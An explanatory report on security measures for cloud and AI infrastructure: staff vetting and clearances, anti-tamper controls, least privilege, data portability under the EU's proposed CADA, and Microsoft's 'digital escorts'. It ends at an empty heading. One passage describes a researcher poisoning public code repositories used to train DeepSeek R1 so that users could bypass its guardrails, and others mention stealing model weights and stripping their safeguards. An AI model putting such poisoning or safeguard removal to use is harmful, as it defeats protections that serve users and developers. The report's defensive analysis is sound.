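# Staff vetting, anti-tamper controls and data portability as security measures for cloud and AI infrastructure

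## What are these three measures, and which risks do they address?

In cloud computing, a company (the provider) runs machines and supplies computing power, storage and software from them over a network, on demand. The customer is the organisation whose data or programs run on those machines. Many AI systems run in the cloud because a large model needs more hardware than most organisations want to buy. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing on the proposed EU regulation of that name (CADA), says that without the cloud, companies would have to pay for and maintain their own infrastructure to train and run models.

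A customer that rents machines depends on whoever runs them. An employee of the provider may sell the customer's data. Someone may alter the hardware or software, before or after it reaches the data centre. The provider may stop the service, by choice or on a government's order. Staff vetting, anti-tamper controls and data portability are security measures against these three risks, respectively.

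Vetting is an inquiry into a person's reliability, made by or for a government or to a defined standard, and often repeated. It goes deeper than screening, which is an employer's check of identity, work history and criminal record before hiring. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, based on vetting, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Anti-tamper controls are physical or logical measures that prevent, reveal or respond to unauthorised changes to hardware, firmware or software. Examples include a seal that breaks when someone opens a server and a chip that will not start code with the wrong digital signature. Portability is the ability to move data, software and models to another provider and have them work there. Most of the difficulty is in getting them to work after the move, since a copy of a database is of little use if the program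 that reads it runs only at the old provider.

### The layers of an AI cloud

Suppose a public health agency with no data centre uses a commercial provider to run an AI model on patient records. Each night the agency sends new records to the provider's machines, where the model flags patients who may need an earlier appointment, and the agency gets the list back in the morning. Along the way, the records pass through several layers that different people can access.

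The bottom layer is the building, with its power supply, cooling, cameras and locked doors. Data-centre technicians there replace failed disks and remove old machines, so they handle the agency's storage at some point. The racks hold servers and accelerators, which are specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, that do the heavy computation for AI. Chip designers, factories, board assemblers and shippers all handled this equipment before the technicians did.

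Firmware is code that is stored on the hardware and starts each component before any operating system loads. Hardware suppliers write it and issue updates, which the provider's administrators install. The customer can see almost nothing of the firmware, although a malicious change to it can survive a complete reinstallation of all the software above it.

The management software runs above the firmware and lets the provider control all its machines at once. It creates virtual machines (software-defined computers, many of which can share one server), assigns storage to customers and distributes updates. Administrators hold the credentials for this software, and one with the right account may be able to reach thousands of customers' systems from a desk, while a technician working on the hardware can reach one rack. Support engineers have access less often. When the agency reports that its model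 has crashed, an engineer may need the logs or a copy of the machine's memory to find the fault, and that engineer may work for a contractor in another country.

The customer's own software comes next, and how much of it the agency controls depends on the type of service it rents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes three types, according to the European Parliament briefing. A customer that rents infrastructure gets bare virtual machines and installs the operating system itself. One that rents a platform runs its own applications with the provider's tools. One that rents an application gets finished software, such as an office suite, and leaves nearly everything underneath to the provider's staff.

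The data and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are at the top. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model, one whose weights they keep private, and that a thief could run it without the developer's protections. Many safeguards are built into the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so a thief could also remove them and pass the model on. The agency will care more about its records than about the weights, but if it has trained the model further on those records, the weights may also carry traces of patient data.

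An insider is anyone with legitimate access to any of these layers who could misuse it, including contractors and support engineers. A government seldom has to break in, because it can act through insiders and their employers. For example, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the American government to direct communications providers to give it access to foreigners' messages. *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*, an issue brief on CADA from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), explains that this law defines a provider by its access to communications or, since 2024, to the equipment that carries or stores them, and that it also covers the provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents. An Australian law of 2022 allows the government to compel a firm to install software on systems of national significance and, as a last resort, allows the country's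 signals intelligence agency to take control of the firm. *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticises the Australian law for giving firms no clear route to an independent review.

A weakness low in the stack can undo the protection above it. Even the most advanced deployments of protected processors depend on dozens of components, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a failure in any one of them can expose the model weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets very strict requirements for AI developers, therefore divides the work into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. Vetting belongs under personnel, and anti-tamper controls fall under several of the other streams. Portability has no stream of its own, and the standard's cap on how much data can leave the enclaves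 that hold the weights conflicts with it, because a customer who wants to change provider needs to move the model out.

### What there is to protect

Security specialists sort the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. It is lost if an administrator copies the agency's patient files. Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the data or the system. It is lost if someone alters the model so that it passes over certain patients, even if no file leaks. Availability means that the service works when the customer needs it. It is lost if the agency's list doesn't arrive one morning.

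Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply these terms to the most advanced AI systems. They judge that work on protecting model weights has partly addressed confidentiality, that market incentives protect availability well, and that integrity gets too little attention. Market incentives do encourage providers to prevent accidental outages, which lose them revenue and customers, but they protect less well against a government order to suspend service, which a provider must obey despite losing the same revenue.

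The protection data needs also depends on whether it is being stored, sent or used. Data at rest is in storage, like the patient files on the provider's disks. Data in transit is moving across a network, like the same files going from a hospital to the data centre. Data in use is in a machine's memory while a program works on it, as when the model reads a file.

Encryption protects data well at rest and in transit, but data in use is harder to protect because the machine has to decrypt a file into memory before the model can read it. The main technical solution is confidential computing, which processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose memory should stay unreadable even to the machine's operator. ICLE found that neither the draft EU certification scheme for cloud services nor the EU's existing security rules for cloud providers cover encryption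 of data in use.

Who holds the keys matters as much as whether the data is encrypted. Often the provider both encrypts the customer's files and manages the keys, so it can decrypt the files whenever somebody with authority insists. Customer-held keys are encryption keys known only to the customer. With these, the agency encrypts each file in its own offices, and the provider stores data that it cannot read. If the agency loses the key, nobody at the provider can recover the files. Customer-held keys also protect the archive better than the nightly run, because the files have to be readable on the provider's machine during the run. Somebody also has to confirm that only the customer has the keys; ICLE mentions copies, escrow and support processes as ways that others might get them.

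### Which measure bears on which risk

The table sets five risks to the agency against the three measures. A dash means that the measure does nothing useful about the risk.

| Risk | Vetting | Anti-tamper controls | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bribed administrator | Yes: lowers the chance that the provider hires or keeps one | Partly: limit what the administrator can read or change unnoticed | – |
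| Altered firmware | Partly: covers the provider's technicians, seldom a supplier's staff | Yes: the main defence | – |
| A coerced software update | – | Partly: work only if someone besides the vendor checks the update | Partly: a way out once the customer finds out |
| A court order for stored data | – | – | – |
| A sudden cut-off | – | Slightly: can block a remote off-switch, cannot make anyone provide a service | Yes, if a working substitute exists |

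Vetting is meant to keep people who might take bribes from becoming administrators. An inquiry may turn up debts or past dishonesty before a person gets credentials, but it can't identify everyone who will take a bribe years later. Technical controls therefore matter too, because a bribed administrator can do less harm if they cannot read the memory of the agency's machine or erase the record of having tried. Banerjee and Aarne call for combining access controls, tamper-proof logging and insider-threat programmes. Portability doesn't help here, because the thief already has the records by the time the agency can move.

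Anti-tamper controls are the main defence against altered firmware. One such control is a check at start-up that compares the code with a known good version. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware about the software it is running, lets the agency make a similar check remotely. These checks can establish that nobody has changed the software since its maker approved it, but not that it was sound to begin with. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The attack needed no insider or access to a server, and if the agency ran a model poisoned in this way, the machine would still pass every check.

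A coerced update raises a similar problem. The engineer who ships it may be loyal and is following a lawful instruction, so vetting would not flag them. The update also carries the vendor's genuine signature, so anti-tamper controls help only if a party other than the vendor inspects new versions before they run. CADA's criteria partly address this. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would require providers that use foreign software, from the second of the proposal's four assurance levels upwards, to block remote features that could tamper with or disrupt a system, including during updates, and to submit security-relevant components to source code audits.

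The row for court orders is empty because the provider hands the data over openly, through honest staff and on machines nobody has tampered with. Customer-held keys close most of this gap, since the provider can then surrender only encrypted files, but they don't protect subscriber data. This normally means details about the account holder, which a provider needs in readable form to run the account. In King v. OVH, an Ontario court ordered the French provider OVH to produce subscriber data from servers in France and other countries outside Canada, and OVH has appealed.

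The agency's protection against a sudden cut-off depends almost entirely on portability and on who cuts off access. If the cloud provider does, and the agency holds a copy of the model's weights, it can run the model on machines elsewhere. If the developer does, and the agency reaches the model only through the developer's own service, it can move its records to another provider but not the model.

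### "Regardless of who owns the provider"

ICLE argues that wherever confidentiality is critical, public bodies should insist on customer-held keys "regardless of who owns the provider". Its reasoning is that a safeguard limits what people can do equally at a French company and an American one. An ownership rule, by contrast, admits only providers owned or controlled from a particular country or group of countries. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented CADA, whose upper levels combine ownership rules with a requirement that staff be EU citizens. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives three reasons: three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, foreign laws can compel access to data, and decisions taken abroad could interrupt services. Nine days later the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable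 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official told Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Supporters of CADA saw this as the danger they had described, but ICLE replied that no ownership rule for cloud providers would have kept the models running. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, also favours looking at controls over data and workloads before the provider's nationality. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue instead that CADA already treats dependence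 on foreign providers too much as a matter of information security, and that it will probably leave that dependence unchanged.

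## How are staff vetted and cleared, and how much does it reveal?

ICLE wants personnel screening and clearance to replace the EU-citizenship requirement in CADA's upper levels. A provider can screen anyone it hires, but only a government can grant clearances, and most people who run commercial clouds never handle classified information. The proposal therefore depends partly on whether governments would vet people who handle unclassified data such as patient records, and partly on how much vetting reveals.

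Britain separates the employer's checks from the government's. Under *National security vetting*, the UK government's guidance on clearance levels, everyone with access to government assets must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer carries out this check, which is not a formal clearance. The three main clearances above it are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV), each adding to the checks below it.

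| Level | Who needs it | What it adds | Formal review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPSS | Anyone with access to government assets | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | – |
| CTC | People close to public figures, material or sites at risk from terrorists | Questionnaire, employer's records, spent convictions, Security Service records | After 10 years |
| SC | People with long-term, uncontrolled access to SECRET material | Credit and financial history | After 10 years |
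| DV | People with frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees | After 7 years |

Contractors face a review sooner, after five years for CTC and seven for SC, if their firm lacks a Facility Security Clearance (the government's approval for a company to hold classified material).

Technical staff may need a clearance even if they never open a secret document. SC and DV also apply to people who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage", which describes an administrator of a cloud that holds secret files. The United States has a similar category called sensitive positions, whose holders could seriously harm national security with or without access to classified information. The country also has public trust positions, where misconduct could damage government operations but not national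 security. A contractor who runs systems for a federal health agency might hold one and go through a background check without getting a clearance.

### A clearance from sponsorship to withdrawal

Suppose an American cloud provider wants one of its administrators to work on a system that holds secret files for a government department. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide for applicants published by the research organisation RAND, divides vetting into up to six steps.

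The first is sponsorship by a government agency for a job that requires classified access; the administrator cannot apply alone. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley et al., 2026) adds that the applicant must be a US citizen.

The administrator then fills in a detailed questionnaire about their past and may have to give fingerprints. The agency uses the answers for a first round of checks on identity, citizenship, credit and police records. If these raise no concern, it may issue an interim clearance, which lets the administrator start some of the work before being interviewed. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees American vetting, estimates that about 80% of workers do not have to wait for a final decision to start work. That figure covers federal vetting in general,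 including low-risk jobs, and only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

In the fourth step, an investigator compares the questionnaire with records and, where the level requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of these investigations. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then reviews the file and decides the case by applying written criteria.

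The criteria are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. They cover thirteen subjects: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Very few facts disqualify an applicant automatically. Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs good and bad information together, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, and whether somebody could use it to pressure them. If the administrator once ran up large gambling debts, the adjudicator would want to know how long ago that was and whether it could happen again. The adjudicator must refuse clearance if doubt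 remains. An agency can also approve somebody with a warning, or make a recorded exception if it can manage the risk another way.

The process depends heavily on what applicants disclose about themselves, and the guidelines treat a deliberate falsehood as a serious concern. The guidelines also state, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An investigator may discover that the administrator has supported a violent movement. If the investigator finds no such support, the administrator may be loyal or may have hidden it. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add a polygraph, but an adjudicator is not allowed to deny a clearance solely because of the examiner's reading of the charts.

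A favourable decision makes the administrator eligible for a clearance. Before they can open a particular file, a sponsor must also grant them access, and their work must require them to know what is in it.

The last step is continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking cleared people against databases. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and agency-specific information. Cleared people must also report certain life changes and worrying behaviour by others, and update their questionnaire every five years. Previously, the government reinvestigated them every five to ten years, so trouble in the second year might go unnoticed for several more. DCSA stopped offering those periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

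Walsh and colleagues write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now in continuous vetting. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts enrolment at 78% in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), and at 54% for public trust positions without a national security role. The council expects to enrol everyone by September 2028.

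If an alert raises a concern about the administrator, an adjudicator considers whether they reported the matter themselves, told the truth and sought help. The adjudicator also considers whether to suspend their access until the case is decided. An agency that withdraws a clearance must offer a review, but the guidelines create no right enforceable in court.

In Britain, United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) investigates and recommends, but the department sponsoring the clearance makes the final decision and can reject that advice. *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026), a set of official British documents, includes a note of a meeting at which the prime minister learned that the Foreign Office had granted Mandelson Developed Vetting against the vetting officer's recommendation when he became ambassador to Washington. The prime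 minister had not known that a department could do this. According to *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026), Sir Adrian Fulford is chairing a review of the lessons. A customer who hears that a provider's engineer holds a clearance learns what the sponsoring department decided, which may differ from what the vetting officer advised.

### How long it takes

In the first three months of 2026, American high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, took 85. The Performance Accountability Council's targets are 75 and 40 days. Its averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

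Defence contractors' employees, the closest comparison for a cloud provider's staff, wait longer. They waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a first Secret one, according to DCSA figures reported by the trade news site ClearanceJobs. Over half of that time was spent waiting for a decision after the investigation had ended. A provider that loses a cleared administrator could need eight months to clear a replacement, unless it finds someone who already holds a clearance or the government grants an interim one.

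American figures on how long clearances take have been unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found errors in 86% of the timeliness data it analysed from seven agencies. A third were wrong by 20% or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials say they have corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, but discrepancies remain. For the same quarter of 2026, the council's main report lists 121,000 pending DCSA investigations, while its supplement lists more than 152,000.

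The trend in clearance times is easier to establish than their exact length. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The time for high-risk cases then fell from 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 148 days in the next quarter.

British vetting fell far behind its targets after the pandemic. UKSV aimed to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* found that it finished only 15% of CTC and SC cases on time in September 2022, and 7% of DV cases in April 2022. In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that UKSV was meeting its targets, but he declined to release detailed data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). Australia publishes more. Its vetting agency, AGSVA, reported in November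 2026 that Negative Vetting 1, which allows access to secret material, had taken 70 days over the previous twelve months, which matched its target but was slower than the 53 days it took in the last financial year.

### What ordinary cloud rules ask

Most cloud staff work under much lighter rules. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard on managing information security, requires an employer to check people's backgrounds before they join and on a continuing basis. The checks must be lawful and proportionate to the risk and the sensitivity of the information. The employer chooses which checks to run, so two certified providers may know very different amounts about their administrators.

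The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to take measures on human resources security. Under a 2024 implementing regulation, a provider must decide which roles require background verification and complete it before people start in those roles. The same applies to direct suppliers' staff where their role calls for it. The regulation does not list checks that every provider must make, or require a government inquiry or a particular citizenship.

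FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, is more specific. A provider has to assign a risk level to each position, screen people before giving them access, and screen some of them again later. Revision 5 of the programme requires a new investigation after five years for a Top Secret clearance and after ten for a Secret one, but none for low-risk positions and most moderate-risk ones. The government has largely abandoned this model of periodic reinvestigation for its own workforce.

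The Defense Department's rules for cloud providers are stricter. Its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, first published in 2015, reserves access to controlled but unclassified military data for "US persons", who include permanent residents as well as citizens, and requires a background investigation. Staff on systems with secret data must be citizens with a clearance. (Microsoft nevertheless let foreign engineers work on military systems with American escorts.)

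An ISO certificate or NIS2 compliance shows only that a cloud provider has a procedure for checking people. If the public health agency that sends its patient records to a commercial cloud wants to know that every administrator with access to them has passed a criminal-record check, its contract needs to require the check and extend that requirement to subcontractors.

### When insiders turn

It is hard to say how many betrayals vetting prevents. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. Researchers can study insiders who were caught, but they cannot count the people vetting deterred or the insiders who were never found out.

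Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the Defense Department, covers 173 people between 1947 and 2007. Among those who began spying after 1990, 37% had no security clearance, so nearly two-thirds had one. Cleared people have the secrets that foreign governments want, so they would make up a large share of spies even if vetting worked well, and the figure therefore doesn't measure how often vetting fails. It does mean that a clearance is weak evidence about any one person. Two-thirds of the post-1990 group had volunteered to spy, so watching for foreign recruiters would not have been enough.

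The timing matters more for a provider's hiring. In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the British government's adviser on protective security, published a study of about 120 insider cases in UK organisations. Only 6% of the insiders had joined with the intention of abusing their access, while 76% had decided on it by themselves after they were hired. Even a perfect test of intentions at the job interview would therefore have stopped about seven people. (The centre then used "insider" only for those who misused their access or meant to. Martin and Mercer note that its successor widened the term in 2023 to everyone with access, so counts from before and after are not comparable.)

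Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He later passed two polygraph examinations and paid $540,000 in cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. It is rarer for a spy to be recruited before joining an agency, as Ana Montes was. She was already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she stayed there for sixteen years.

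Sabotage by technical staff is closer to the risk in a cloud. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. About 30% of the insiders had an arrest record, so a criminal-record check would not have flagged most of them. About 80% had caused concern at work beforehand through their behaviour, and most acted after a dismissal, a dispute or a similar setback. The databases used in continuous vetting would pick up an arrest or a sudden debt, but probably not a quarrel with a manager. More than half of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, and the most useful measure against them would have been closing their accounts and changing shared passwords on the day they left.

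Warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Many people quarrel with their manager or fall into debt without ever harming their employer, and a study of known offenders cannot show how many.

### Why most flagged people are innocent

In a hypothetical example, a provider employs 10,000 people, 10 of whom will one day steal data or sabotage a system. Its vetting flags 60% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other employees.

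The vetting flags 6 of the 10 future offenders and misses the other 4. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 honest employees, or about 500 people. The chance that a flagged person is a future offender is therefore 6 in about 506, or about 1.2%.

If the provider removes everyone flagged, the vetting still cuts the share of offenders among the remaining staff from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400. But it also removes about 83 honest people for each offender. Even if it caught all 10 offenders, 98% of the people flagged would be innocent, because honest employees far outnumber offenders. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.06%.

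Treating a flag as a reason to ask questions therefore makes more sense. Suppose an interview and a closer look at the records identify 90% of the offenders among the 506 and clear 90% of the honest people. The provider would then turn away about 50 honest people instead of 500, and would still stop 5 of the 6 offenders. Following up on flags takes a lot of work, however. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA's backlog of cases needing follow-up after a continuous-vetting alert grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

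The 60% detection rate is also optimistic for a check made at hiring. If most offenders turn later, as in the British study, many of the 10 have nothing to hide when they are hired. UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* describes vetting as a "snapshot", and UKSV asks line managers to help maintain confidence in vetted staff. Repeat checks give the provider more chances to notice a change but also produce more false alarms. If each yearly check wrongly flagged a new random 5% of honest staff, 23% of honest staff would have had at least one false alarm after five years.

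False alarms are unlikely to be random. The American guidelines treat relatives, property or business interests abroad as possible grounds for concern, so an immigrant will probably face more questions than a colleague whose whole family lives in the United States. Someone wrongly refused cannot prove that they would have stayed honest, and the agency never learns that it made a mistake. A provider can limit the harm by telling people why it refused them, having a different person hear any appeal, and offering those it refuses a job without sensitive access.

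### Citizenship as a substitute

A citizenship rule, like the one in CADA's upper levels, is attractive to whoever has to enforce it because checking a passport takes minutes, while completing a clearance takes months. But such a rule would admit an EU citizen whom nobody has investigated and exclude a Canadian whose government has vetted them several times.

ICLE adds that EU member states differ in how they regard hostile powers, and that some could, knowingly or not, let front companies or intelligence agents operate under an EU label. For some sensitive work, ICLE would therefore rather trust certain allies outside the EU than trust every member state.

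The 173 spies Herbig studied were Americans, so citizenship does not prevent espionage. Her study cannot show whether foreign staff would have been safer or more dangerous, because the United States hardly ever gives them comparable access. She found that spies after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens with ties abroad. This supports asking about foreign ties, as vetting does. Checking only that someone is a citizen would not reveal those ties.

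The better argument for requiring citizenship is that a state can find out more about its own citizens and can do more afterwards. Investigators can search their own country's police, tax and security records, but they need another country's help to search its records. However, what they can find also depends partly on residence. The British guidance warns that a person's residency may affect the checks, and a foreigner who has lived in London for twenty years has probably left more British records than a citizen who grew up overseas.

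Citizenship matters more for prosecution. A state can try anyone who commits a crime on its territory, but it has to catch them first. Many countries refuse to extradite their own nationals, so a foreign administrator who steals data and flies home may escape prosecution. Within the EU, the European arrest warrant largely removes this obstacle, so a French court can usually get a German suspect from Germany. An EU-citizenship rule therefore has some practical justification, but it helps much less if the suspect flees to a country outside the EU. Even an ally that extradites its nationals would be unlikely to hand over someone who had acted on that ally's orders.

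A home government can also put pressure on its citizens through their families and property. American adjudicators consider not only a person's citizenship but also which country their contacts live in and whether that country is known to target Americans. ICLE points out that a foreign state could detain a provider's employees when they travel, a risk that EU citizens face too.

The United States requires both citizenship and vetting for access to its own secrets. In rare cases it gives a foreigner with special skills a Limited Access Authorization, which covers information classified no higher than Secret. The British baseline check, by contrast, verifies whether a person has the right to work in the country, which many foreigners have.

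Allied governments already rely on each other's vetting when they exchange secrets. Under a security-of-information agreement, each side promises to protect the other's classified material to an agreed standard and to show it only to people with a suitable clearance. A German official can read an American document on a German clearance, without an American investigation. The EU and the United States concluded such an agreement in 2007. In Britain, one reason a person may need SC or DV is to access another country's classified material.

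These agreements cover classified information, and a hospital's patient records are normally not classified, so the agreements do not oblige a European health agency to accept an American administrator's clearance as proof of reliability. If the EU wanted to use allied vetting instead of a citizenship requirement for ordinary public services, it would need a vetting standard for unclassified cloud work, governments willing to do the vetting, and a decision about whose results to accept. Recognition has been difficult even within the American government. Agencies are supposed to honour each other's clearances, but one agency may not accept a risk that another does, and GAO found in 2024 that the officials in charge lacked reliable data on how often agencies honour them.

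## What limits vetted staff once they have access?

Most of the insiders in the British study of about 120 cases decided to abuse their access after they were hired, so a provider cannot rely on vetting alone. It can also limit what each employee can reach and for how long, and require a second person's approval. These controls help when an honest administrator makes a mistake or a criminal steals an administrator's password, neither of which vetting addresses.

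### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the public health agency's model crashes halfway through processing the patient records. The agency reports the fault, and the provider assigns it to a support engineer.

The engineer starts with few permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, an account can do only what its holder's job requires. This engineer can see that the machine ran out of memory at 2.14 a.m., but cannot open the patient files or reach another customer's systems. Permissions pile up as people change jobs, so the provider has to keep removing them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs Medicare, wants cloud providers to remove privileged access in real time when an employee leaves or no longer needs it. In its *IS 0100 Cloud Security Requirements*, CMS also asks for records of when somebody requested the removal and when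 it happened.

Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone. The engineer suspects a faulty driver and can write a fix, but a different team installs software on the live machines, and neither team manages the logs. To get a malicious change onto the agency's machine, the engineer would have to deceive or recruit someone on the installation team.

Before writing the fix, the engineer wants to examine the crashed machine. A colleague must first approve the engineer's request. The colleague checks that a customer reported a fault, that the request covers only this machine, and that the planned commands make sense for a memory problem.

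The provider's system then gives the engineer temporary access to that machine, for example for two hours. With permanent access, the engineer might hold the same power all year but need it on only three or four nights, and anyone who stole the password could use it at any time.

Because the examination might expose patient data, the provider also asks the agency for permission. Microsoft sells this feature as Customer Lockbox and Google as Access Approval. The agency may not be able to tell whether the examination is technically necessary, but it can check whether the request matches a fault it reported. If nobody at the agency is awake to approve the request, the repair waits and the morning list is late. Microsoft's version also makes exceptions for some emergencies and for legal demands for data, so it does not prevent disclosure under a court order.

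While the engineer works, the machine sends a record of every command to a separate log that the engineer cannot edit. Each entry commonly includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if somebody alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the provider should regularly give the latest one to another team or to the customer. Logs mostly help after an incident, and only if someone reads them.

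On an ordinary server, an administrator can open a command line and type any command, but some servers go further in limiting operators and give them no login at all. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that its Nitro servers give staff no way to log in or read a customer's memory. Staff can only use a fixed set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. On such a server, the engineer could restart the agency's virtual machine or move it to healthy hardware, but could not look through the patient files even with everyone's approval. If the fault was in the agency's own software, the agency would have to select and send the relevant logs. The people who write and release the server's software matter more under this design, because an update could add a way in. Attestation can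 help a customer check which software is running.

Providers also need a way to act when the approval system is down. Many keep an emergency account that skips the approvals and alerts the security team when used. Customers may want to ask how often staff use this account, since the other controls provide little protection if they use it every week.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had helped to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands. The data on these systems was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations.

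The arrangement arose because the Defense Department let only "US persons" handle such data, while Microsoft relied on engineers in India, China and the EU. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the department had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley thought this would make moving to the cloud too expensive for the government, and described escorts as "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy remembered opposing the use of escorts as too risky and being overruled. Crowley did not recall the discussion. Microsoft began using escorts around 2016, the year it won approval to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data.

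Typically, when a Microsoft product needed support, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a Teams call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system. At one contractor, Insight Global, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month.

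Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts would have no idea if a script named something like "fix_servers.sh" was harmful. He added that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that an escort at least provided "a recording and a witness".

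Some of this testimony is anonymous, but Insight Global's job advertisement supports it. The main requirement was a Secret clearance. Technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have", and pay started at $18 an hour. Insight Global replied that it assesses candidates' technical abilities and trains its hires.

Microsoft defended the system, telling ProPublica that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that escorts were trained in protecting data and in the specific commands they would use. It also cited monitoring, automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, which checked whether requests were safe and included a review by an employee in the United States. The company would not explain how Lockbox worked. In Customer Lockbox, a separate process, the customer decides whether to approve a request. Pradeep Nair, a former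 vice president who helped develop the escort model, said that audit logs could reveal problems and that the remaining risk was minimal.

When the person typing could not understand the commands, the engineers who wrote them largely controlled what happened, even though Microsoft is right that they did not type into the system themselves. The engineers also learned details of how the federal cloud worked, which would be useful to an attacker. ProPublica did not find that anyone had used an escorted session for an attack, but said it would be difficult to know whether anyone had.

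#### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that the company had given in February 2025 to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency. The 125-page plan describes "Escorted Access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. The plan does not refer to China, and it does not mention that these people included foreigners working abroad or that the escorts might work for a staffing company.

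DISA accepted the plan. When ProPublica first asked about digital escorts, a DISA spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and told the reporter that nobody seemed to know anything about the escorts. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed officials for not asking "the perfect question", but also said Microsoft should admit it had been wrong.

An outside assessor, Kratos, had also checked Microsoft's compliance. Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, as the government's rules allow. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos rejected a former Microsoft employee's claim that companies pay for the result they want. It did not say whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreigners.

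#### What followed

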